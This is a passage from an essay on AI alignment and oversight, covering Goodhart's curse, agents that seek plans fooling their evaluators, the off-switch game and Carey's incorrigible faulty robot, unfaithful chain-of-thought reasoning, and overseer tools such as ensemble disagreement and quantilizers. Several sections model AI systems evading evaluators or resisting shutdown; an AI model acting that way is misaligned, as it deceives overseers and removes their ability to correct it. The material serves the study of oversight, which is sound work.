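The opposing argument starts from the fact that a planner compares plans by their scores rather than their outcomes, and picks the plan with the best score. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* applies this to an AI whose scores come from an imperfect statement of human values. Let $V$ be what people really value and $U$ the utility function that the AI ends up with. Even without ill will, a powerful agent that maximises $U$ will tend to find places where $U$ is higher than $V$, because those places are especially likely to have a very high $U$. Yudkowsky expects the problem to get worse as AI becomes more capable, since a wider search can find smaller flaws.

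In one of Yudkowsky's examples, five plans are each worth 10, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. Another five are each worth −20, and its estimates of those have a standard deviation of 100. All the estimates are right on average, but the agent will pick one of the bad plans about 90 per cent of the time, typically expecting a value of around 100. An observer who saw only that the agent reliably chose harmful plans over good ones might reasonably conclude that it had a harmful goal.

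Developers could make the AI treat $U$ as an estimate to improve, but Yudkowsky replies that they must still define a formal target $T$ for it to estimate. As the AI learns and thinks more, $U$ approaches $T$, but nothing brings $T$ closer to $V$. The gap between $U$ and $T$ is an evaluation error, and the gap between $T$ and $V$ is a goal error.

Suppose the developers define human values by some property of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it is unsure what $T$ recommends, so it treats human protests as evidence and avoids drastic plans. Later it scans a brain in detail and finds that, under the definition, the best plan is to give everyone heroin. It is now certain about $T$, so protests no longer give it any evidence. The definition was wrong from the start, but the AI's uncertainty protected people from it until the scan.

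Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. Neth shows in *Against Proxy Optimization* that maximising an imperfect score, or proxy, doesn't always lead to disaster. Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the proxy ignores some features people value. Maximising the proxy eventually pushes every ignored feature to its lowest possible value. Whether people end up worse off depends on where they started and how low that value is.

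In Neth's example, true utility is $x + y$, perhaps happiness plus beauty. Limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither $x$ nor $y$ can fall below 0. The best possible total is about 6.6. An agent that maximises $x$ alone ends with $x$ at 4.25 and $y$ at 0. Total utility falls if both started at 3 but rises slightly if both started at 2. If $y$ could fall to −10, the same agent would end with a total of about −5.7.

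### Turner's argument

Yudkowsky's argument concerns errors in the scores. Alex Turner (2022), in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, objects to making high scores the goal at all. Turner imagines a mother who can choose whether her child cares about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. Both choices may lead to the same behaviour until a child who cares about her judgement finds a way to impress her without working.

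The argument has five premises:

1. An agent whose aim is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly has high ratings as its goal. Good results matter to it only as a means to high ratings.
2. A capable agent can consider an enormous range of plans.
3. People can't build an evaluator that judges all of these plans correctly. Some bad plans will get extremely high ratings, including plans that work by deceiving the evaluator.
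4. The agent therefore has a reason to look for such plans, and it will get better at finding them as it becomes more capable.
5. An agent can use evaluations without making high evaluations its goal. If it cares about the result itself, it will also choose what to think about by the results it expects, so it has no reason to look for plans that would fool it.

Turner concludes that developers should try to build the second kind of agent, instead of an evaluator that nobody can fool.

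The Go attacks support the third premise, since even a superhuman evaluator failed against an opponent that plays like a beginner. The motive in the first premise matters less than the argument implies. In best-of-N selection, the language model doesn't aim for a high score when it writes its answers, yet overrated answers still get selected. Turner partly accepts this and warns against any exhaustive search for the highest score, whatever the agent's motive. The motive makes things worse when an agent can study its evaluator and design plans to fool it. KataGo doesn't do this, because the attacker searched for the weaknesses.

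The fifth premise is the most doubtful, because someone has to give the agent the right values. Turner's usual example is an AI meant to make diamonds. If its trainers reward it for a picture of a diamond that they mistake for a real diamond, it may come to value pictures. The trainers only have to judge the plans that come up in training, which is easier than judging every possible plan, but a mistake in judging those plans can still produce a goal error.

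A commenter under Turner's post argues that the original problem returns as an agent matures. If the hard-working child moves to a tropical island, with online lessons and a grandmother who never disciplines him, his old habits no longer fit, so he has to make hard work an explicit aim and look for plans that serve it. The commenter expects a superintelligent AI to do this with all its values and eventually combine them into one function to maximise, and Goodhart's law would then apply again. Another commenter doubts that an agent would find this worthwhile, since someone who values time with their family wouldn't first spend years working out an exact ranking of every possible family life. Both are predictions about agents far more capable than the ones in these experiments.

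### An agent that doubts its evaluator

Turner quotes a reply from Vivek Hebbar. Suppose an agent treats its evaluator as an imperfect estimate of what it really values. It can then use the evaluator to rate the plan "search widely and carry out whatever scores highest". The evaluator can predict that a wide search would probably find a bad plan with a mistakenly high score, so it gives the search plan a low rating and the agent doesn't carry it out. Turner likes this reply but doubts that people work this way.

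This is metareasoning, since the agent judges a search by its expected effect on the final decision. The reply is sound up to a point, but it depends on how often the agent thinks its evaluator is wrong. Suppose the agent can compare 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 plans, whose values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its evaluator scores nearly all of them correctly, but one plan in 1,000 gets the top score when it is really worth −10.

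| Plans compared | Real average result | Result the agent expects if it thinks one plan in a million fools it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.32 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | −5.1 | 3.23 |
| 10,000 | −10 | 3.71 |

Two agents know that they can misjudge some plans, and both reason correctly from what they believe about how often this happens. One knows the true rate, compares ten plans, and does fairly well. The other believes the rate is one in a million, so it compares 10,000 plans and almost always chooses one worth −10.

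Knowing which plans to distrust is much more useful than knowing even the right rate. An agent that could recognise the deceptive plans would discard them, compare the other 10,000 or so and get about 3.85. *All I know is Goodhart* claims more generally that using every known uncertainty can reduce or remove the Goodhart effect. But the agent has to be uncertain about the plans it misjudges. Yudkowsky points out that a wide search will favour plans the agent is confident and wrong about, because its caution doesn't apply to them.

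The reply also requires the agent to treat its evaluator as an estimate of something else. Suppose a version of KataGo had to use its current network to decide whether to accept a repaired one. The repaired network would sometimes play a move to protect a ring. Because the current network rates the ring as safe, it would rate that move as slightly wasteful, and KataGo might reject the repair. An evaluation error would then be enough to cause resistance to correction, which people usually associate with a wrong goal.

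### Logical uncertainty and parts that search

An agent may already have all the information it needs to find the fault in its evaluator. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the exact laws and starting state of its world but can work out only a few of the consequences. Such an agent has trouble even learning from evidence, because it can't tell how well a theory fits an observation until it works out what the theory predicts. They call computational uncertainty "logical uncertainty".

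KataGo is in a similar position. The rules of Go settle whether the opponent can capture the ring, but the evaluator that rates the ring as safe also guides what the program calculates. The program is therefore unlikely to run the calculations that would expose the error. Copying human judgement wouldn't solve this either. Demski and Garrabrant note that people couldn't be trusted to judge proposals that a powerful search had selected because they appeal to people.

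An agent can also contain parts that search on its behalf. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a house-building agent assigns the stairs to a part that only designs stairs. The part needs a simpler goal than the whole agent, or it would be a second house-builder. But with a simpler goal, it may design excellent stairs that spoil the house. If the rest of the agent judges the stairs by a score, Turner's problem can also arise inside the agent, because the part may score higher by making the stairs look good than by improving them.

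Training may create such parts by accident. Demski and Garrabrant define a "mesa-optimizer" as an optimiser found by another search process. For example, training that selects for making pizza might produce a system that aims to knead dough. Developers can therefore end up with the wrong goal at two points, when they choose what to train for and when training produces a system with its own goal.

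Some researchers now consider computational uncertainty a less pressing obstacle to alignment than it once seemed. Much of the earlier interest came from the idea that a very capable AI might start as a program that rewrote its own readable code. Such a program would have to trust a successor whose code it had written but whose conclusions it couldn't predict. A contributor to the forum LessWrong argues that, with neural networks, an AI would probably train its successor instead of editing trillions of parameters, and so would face the same alignment problem that human developers face today.

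The contributor compares these developers to a neuroscientist who has complete recordings of a brain but no time to process them all. In practice, the neuroscientist might as well have less detailed recordings. Developers can likewise run a network on any input, but they don't know which inputs it will receive. Ordinary experiments can reduce that uncertainty.

Researchers found the ring attack by training an opponent and studying its games, without any theory of logical uncertainty, which supports this view. But the argument is about what developers know about a network. A planner still has to judge which of its own calculations to trust, and it can get this wrong. Demski and Garrabrant mostly avoid linking their puzzles to specific AI failures, and defend the work as a way to replace confused basic concepts.

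### Testing an error by its remedy

The remedy for a computation error is more computation with the same scores, the remedy for an evaluation error is better scores with the same objective, and the remedy for a goal error is a different objective. Trying these remedies in order can show whether an error concerns competence or alignment.

| Case | More computation | Better scores | Different objective |
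|---|---|---|---|
| UCT in a chess trap | Yes, but sometimes very slowly | Yes | Not needed |
| KataGo's ring | In some positions | Yes, for rings like those in training | Not needed |
| Overoptimised PRM | Often no, and more candidates can make it worse | Yes, if they match correctness | Depends on what counts as the objective |

The order matters because a program with perfect scores would need to look only one move ahead, so perfect scores would fix every computation error. The computing budget matters too, because in a finite game like Go, unlimited search would reach the true results and fix every evaluation error.

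The chess trap is a computation error, since a modest minimax search finds the refutation that UCT misses.

With more search, KataGo found a winning move in most of the ring positions that Wang and colleagues took from an earlier attacker's games, so those misjudgements are computation errors. Even an enormous search failed to find one in the positions from the final attacker's games, so those are evaluation errors at any practical search budget. None of them is a goal error, because the rules of Go define winning independently of KataGo's scores. The sceptic is therefore right about this case.

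Errors in the PRM are harder to classify. If the objective is a correct answer, the PRM estimates the right thing poorly, which is an evaluation error. But the search program only selects for high PRM scores, and it succeeds at that. In mathematics, an answer key can settle the matter because it defines success separately from the PRM. But if a company trains a reward model on people's ratings of helpfulness and the program finds answers that the model overrates, the company may have no other definition of helpfulness to check against. It then can't tell whether the model estimates the right goal poorly or the wrong goal accurately, so the sceptic can't dismiss the error as mere incompetence.

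The test's result also depends on whether we count the stair-designing part or the whole system as the agent. The stair-designing part does exactly what its goal requires, so the fault in that part is a goal error. The same fault is an evaluation error for the whole agent, which wrongly treated a high score for the stairs as a sign of a better house.

A single reward can also mix goals with beliefs about how to reach them, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Suppose a delivery company deducts one point per minute and adds ten for using main roads, because it believes they are more reliable. One evening the main road takes 30 minutes and a back road takes 25. The planner predicts both times correctly and still takes the main road, because it scores −20 and the back road scores −25. More search or better traffic forecasts won't change that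 choice. The company has to change the reward, so the test classifies this as a goal error, even though the company wanted the right thing and was only mistaken about the roads.

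## What an overseer of a planner can detect and correct

An overseer, whether a person or another program, can't check every plan. If it reviews only the plans the planner is unsure of, it will miss mistakes in plans the planner is confident about.

Suppose a planner is 99 per cent sure its plan will succeed, where success is worth 1 and failure 0. By its own beliefs, perfect advice could help only in the remaining 1 per cent of cases, so advice is worth at most 0.01. If asking reduces the value of the outcome by 0.02, the planner won't ask. But if plans of this kind actually succeed only 5 per cent of the time, an adviser who could always supply a working plan would be worth 0.95. The value of computation is calculated the same way, with a simulation in place of the adviser, so the same overconfidence stops the planner from both asking and searching further.

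The planner's confidence doesn't help the overseer sort plans either. Suppose the planner gives 99 per cent to each of 1,000 plans and is right about 990 of them, which succeed 99 per cent of the time. The other ten are of a kind it misjudges, and they succeed 5 per cent of the time. Those ten account for about half of the expected failures (9.5 out of 19.4), but they have the same stated confidence as the rest. Reviewing them would catch 9.5 failures on average, compared with about 0.2 for ten plans chosen at random.

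### The off-switch game

A planner that is unsure whether its plan is good has a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot has a plan worth $U$ to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

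If the person always decides correctly, proposing the plan is never worse than the alternatives. Its advantage over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\bigr\}$$

The first term is what the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Both are positive if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the theorem that free information never hurts, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether $U$ is positive.

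The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and a fallible person can then reverse it. In this example the plan is worth either 10 or −20:

| Robot's belief that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

The more confident robot acts at once in the last column, because it expects the person to block good plans more often than bad ones. That may be right, just as a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

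The kind of mistakes the person makes also matters. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people err mostly when little is at stake. They allow the plan with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta = 2$, the person would block the good plan less than 1 per cent of the time, and even the more confident robot would defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and warns against building such systems on learned models that don't represent uncertainty.

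The game is about uncertainty over what people want, but the calculation works for any uncertainty about $U$, including uncertainty about consequences the robot hasn't worked out. It depends on the fact that the person may know something the robot doesn't.

### When the robot is wrong about its own uncertainty

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how easily a programming error can remove a robot's reason to defer to a person. In CIRL, the wider framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goals from the person's behaviour. In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In a tenth of cases, a sign error makes the robot score the −50 as +54. The faulty robot then prefers the risky action whatever the person recommends.

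In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is harmful, which reduces the average result by 2.5. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average is about −1. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to lose a large reward by obeying it.

Carey then tries several repairs:

- **Hard-coding obedience.** If the robot must shut down when told to, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. The average result rises to 0.9. But a faulty robot that can avoid the situations where the switch works will avoid them.
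- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty robot now accepts shutdown, but so does the working one, which then achieves nothing.
- **A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing.** This works if avoiding the switch has a small cost. If avoiding it brings a small gain, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else, it fails.

A wrong prior can have the same effect as the sign error, as with the planner that is 99 per cent sure. Carey therefore argues that shutdown should depend on something much smaller than all the robot's beliefs, such as one module that people can verify. The theorems on deference cannot replace this safeguard, since people need an off switch most when the robot's beliefs are faulty. Later proofs also rely on strong conditions. The proof in *Human Control* (2023) assumes, among other things, that the agent knows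 everything the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

### Uncertainty that more thinking will resolve

The off-switch game has only one decision, and the robot can't delay it to learn more. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers an AI that can. Suppose the AI has narrowed down what people value to two possibilities. A compromise between them would be worth 40 whichever is right. If the AI shuts down, people can achieve 60 without it. If it learns which possibility is right before acting, it expects to achieve 90. The AI therefore prefers shutdown to the compromise, but would rather avoid shutdown and study people before acting. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to observe people, but not necessarily to obey them.

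As Arbital grants, this is harmless if the AI ends up learning what people really value. It is dangerous if the AI's prior leads it to learn something else. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might readily accept advice about colours without ever doubting that it should make paperclips.

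Computational uncertainty is an especially weak reason for a planner to defer, because the planner expects to resolve it by thinking alone. If the penalty is 0.02 for asking a person and 0.005 for finishing the calculation, a planner that trusts its calculation will finish it. It has a reason to ask only if asking carries the smaller penalty, the person's answer would be better, or it has to act before it can finish. Faster hardware weakens these reasons. This does little harm when the planner's scores are sound, because it works out the answer itself, but when they are wrong, more thinking can turn a justified doubt into a confident mistake. A planner that defers after a short search may therefore not defer after a long one, so an overseer should test it with the computing budget it will have in use.

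### Warning signals in a search tree

An overseer who can read the search tree has evidence beyond the planner's stated confidence, such as the gap in visits between the top two moves. An established rule called STOP ends a search once the second-best move couldn't overtake the best even if it received every remaining simulation. With a budget of 1,600 simulations, a search could stop after 1,000 if the best move had 700 visits and the second-best had 90. The rule never changes the chosen move, but it can't apply until half the budget has been used.

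Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Stop*, tried to predict earlier whether a longer search would change the choice. They counted a search as settled once every move it preferred from then on scored about as well as the final choice, using the full search's scores. In 19×19 Go, more than 62 per cent of positions were settled after one simulation out of 6,400.

They tested three predictors on NoGo, a variant of Go that forbids captures. One used only the probability that the policy network gave its top move. Another was a separate network that looked at the position. The last also looked at the tree: each move's prior, share of visits, average value and spread of values, along with the same statistics for the latest half of the search. These are results against the same program using 1,600 simulations for every move:

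| How the program decides when to stop | Average simulations | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed smaller budget | 925 | about 42% |
| Top move's probability | 925 | 48.6% |
| Network that sees the position | 801 | 49% |
| The same, plus a check of the tree after 800 simulations | 591 | 48.5% |

The tree contains useful information. When the program could also search up to 4,000 times on difficult positions, it won 61.4 per cent of games while using about as many simulations on average as its opponent.

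All three predictors were right more than 92 per cent of the time. But fewer than a tenth of the training positions needed more than 160 simulations, so a predictor that always called the search settled at that point would have been right over 90 per cent of the time. More importantly, Lan and colleagues treated the result of the program's own longer search as the truth, so their method predicts only computation errors that the full budget would fix. If the full search makes the same evaluation error, the position counts as settled, and a planner that kept the same wrong evaluation throughout would appear to make no errors.

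Swings in value are another possible warning. If the current best move has received few of the latest simulations, the search may be about to switch moves, which is why Lan and colleagues included the latest half of the simulations separately. The results above don't show how much this trend contributed. In the Go games that AlphaGo and KataGo lost, their value estimates fell only after the decisive mistake, which suggests that a swing can come too late.

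### Disagreement among evaluators

Comparing several programs can reveal errors that one program's tree doesn't show. Suppose two programs each choose the right one of two moves 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors. When they agree, they are right 69 per cent of the time. When they disagree, a random choice between them is right half the time. But if the programs are identical copies, they always agree and are still right only 60 per cent of the time.

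Nagarajan, Marcolino and Tambe (2015), in *Every Team Deserves a Second Chance*, tested this with teams of six Go programs that voted on every move. Each team played 691 games on a 9×9 board. A simple statistical model predicted whether the team had won, using only how often each group of programs had agreed on the chosen move. It was right about 73 per cent of the time for a team of different programs and 64 per cent for six copies of the strongest one, though the two teams won about equally often. A weaker team, made of one program with varied settings, was about as predictable as the diverse team. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the team of copies was harder to predict because copies tend to agree on the same mistakes.

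A warning during the game is more useful to an overseer than a verdict at the end. From about the middle of the game, the predictions matched the result of a much longer search by the strongest program roughly 60 per cent of the time. That is better than chance but far too weak to rely on alone, and the longer search could also be wrong.

Agreement should be stronger evidence that a move is right when there are many possible moves, because independent errors will seldom coincide. If the two programs in the example spread their mistakes evenly over ten wrong moves, then when they agree, they are right 96 per cent of the time. Marcolino, Nagarajan and Tambe likewise found in *Every Team Makes Mistakes, in Large Action Spaces* that predictions of failure improve with the number of possible actions.

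The choice of which predictions to compare also matters. *Query The Agent* (2022) describes an agent that explores mazes by looking for places where its networks disagree. The agent performed much worse when it used disagreement about the value of an action than when it used disagreement about where the action would lead.

A search can also carry an estimate of the evaluator's error up the tree along with its scores, as *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) does. If a program averages 100 scores that each have an error of 0.2, treating the errors as independent would give the average an error of only 0.02. Because one network produced all the scores, their errors may be shared, so the method uses the upper bound of 0.2. An overseer can read the resulting estimate during or after the search, but it depends on good error estimates at the leaves. In *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling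 with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, the model of the evaluator's uncertainty failed once search reached unfamiliar states.

### Planners that ask for help

An overseer can set the rule for when a planner asks for help, instead of leaving the planner to judge what advice is worth. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with a statistical method called conformal prediction. A language model proposes several next actions for a robot and gives each a probability. Beforehand, the developers collect situations in which they know the right action, and find a threshold that the right action's probability exceeds in, say, 90 per cent of them. In use, the robot acts if exactly one action is above the threshold, and otherwise asks a person.

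With a threshold of 0.2, a robot that gives its options probabilities of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02 would act, while one that gives them 0.55, 0.38 and 0.07 would ask which of the first two the person meant. If the model is often confidently wrong in the collected situations, it will often give the right action a low probability, so the threshold falls and the robot asks more often. The method thus corrects overconfidence that shows up in the calibration data, which the planner's own estimate of the value of advice can't do.

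The guarantee holds only on average, over situations like those the developers collected. A robot could meet a 90 per cent target and still fail every time in a rare type of situation that makes up 1 per cent of cases. The guarantee also doesn't cover situations that a search or an attacker has selected because the model misjudges them.

Later work has tried to avoid needless questions and take better account of the stakes. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac gave the language model examples of similar tasks, with explanations, so that its uncertainty would better match the real ambiguity of an instruction. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies how to choose an action from uncertain predictions when some mistakes are much worse than others. A planner that never acts is safe but useless, while one that maximises expected utility may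 accept a substantial chance of serious harm. A cautious planner can instead choose the action whose worst remaining outcome is least bad, and ask for guidance if even that outcome is unacceptable.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A search tree records every position the program examined, how often the program returned to it and what score the position received. The record doesn't show why the network gave that score, but an overseer can see that a move had only three visits and make the program search it further.

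A language-model agent instead leaves a written chain of reasoning, which only partly records what it computed. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint less than half the time. The probe studies showed that a model's internal activity can also contain signs of whether an answer is right.

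The text is still useful because the model has to write down at least some intermediate results when a problem is too hard to solve without writing. A doubt in the text is also a good reason for review, even if the final answer sounds confident. But the absence of a doubt is only weak evidence that the model had no sign of trouble, and the model may have considered alternatives that it didn't write down.

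An overseer can get some of the missing information by experimenting on the agent. The overseer can stop the reasoning early and request an answer, as Caldarella and colleagues did, to see when the agent settled on its choice. Changing a written step and letting the model continue shows whether the answer depended on that step. Running the model several times from scratch on the same problem shows how stable the answer is, although the runs share the model's blind spots, much as copies of a Go program do.

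### Checks and limits outside the planner

An independent evaluator is most useful after the planner has chosen. In the earlier example with 100 options, the chosen option has an average score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. A second evaluator that is unbiased and whose errors are unrelated to the planner's would score it at 1.77 on average, because its errors did not affect the choice. The average gap between the two scores is the overestimate caused by the optimizer's curse.

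This protection weakens if the planner can keep submitting plans until one passes, because the evaluator then becomes part of the search. An evaluator that wrongly accepts one bad plan in 100 has a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one out of 100 bad plans. An overseer should therefore limit resubmissions and treat a long run of rejections as a warning about any plan that finally passes.

Truly independent evaluators may be hard to find. Other Go programs mostly withstood the original attack on KataGo, so one of them might often have detected KataGo's mistake. But even the vision transformer shared the weakness.

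Trained attackers can help test the warning signals because they can supply hundreds of confident mistakes, which are rare in ordinary use. An overseer could measure the margin, the swings and the disagreement in the positions where these mistakes occur, and stop relying on any signal that fails to flag them. A signal that passes this test could still fail against a new attacker, as the repeated attacks on repaired Go programs showed.

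Limiting search gives the planner fewer chances to find an overrated plan, but it can also leave a plan's flaws undiscovered. The overseer can separate these effects by limiting how many plans the planner compares while allowing more computation to check each one. Choosing from ten thoroughly checked plans may be safer than choosing from 10,000 quickly scored ones. The extra checking helps only if it can reach real results or uses a different evaluator, since otherwise it repeats the same error.

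### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how strongly an agent selects for a high score. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designer starts with a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. A $q$-quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random, in proportion to $\gamma$, from the top fraction $q$. At $q=1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it approaches a maximiser.

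No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is thus at most ten times that of the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know the cost. Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected utility while keeping to this limit for every possible cost.

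Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and are accurate, except that one plan in 100,000 gets a top score and causes damage of 1,000 that the score leaves out:

| Plans to choose from | Average score | Expected damage | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

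A maximiser that considered every plan would choose a harmful one. The top 1 per cent has a slightly better net result than the top 10 per cent here, but if harmful plans were ten times as common, the net result would be −7.3 for the top 1 per cent and 0.75 for the top 10 per cent. An overseer who doesn't know how common harmful plans are should therefore choose a larger $q$ and accept a lower average score.

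Limiting how often a quantilizer takes unusual actions protects people from unusual disasters, but it reduces performance most when the best action is one that people rarely take. If people would play a move like Lee Sedol's move 78 only once in 10,000 times, a 0.01-quantilizer would play it at most 1 per cent of the time, even if it ranked the move best.

Whether a quantilizer is the right choice also depends on the effects that the score leaves out. According to *When to use quantilization*, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee when these hidden effects can only be harmful and the base distribution causes little harm on average. If the possible harm has a known limit, maximising may be better. If hidden effects can be hugely good or bad, only imitation gives a guarantee, because a quantilizer might preserve the harms of ordinary behaviour while losing the benefits that offset them.

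MIRI notes that repeated decisions create another difficulty. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately to six decisions in a row can make one sequence of actions a million times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. Quantilizing over complete plans keeps the limit at ten times, but the designer then needs a good estimate of how likely people would be to follow each plan.
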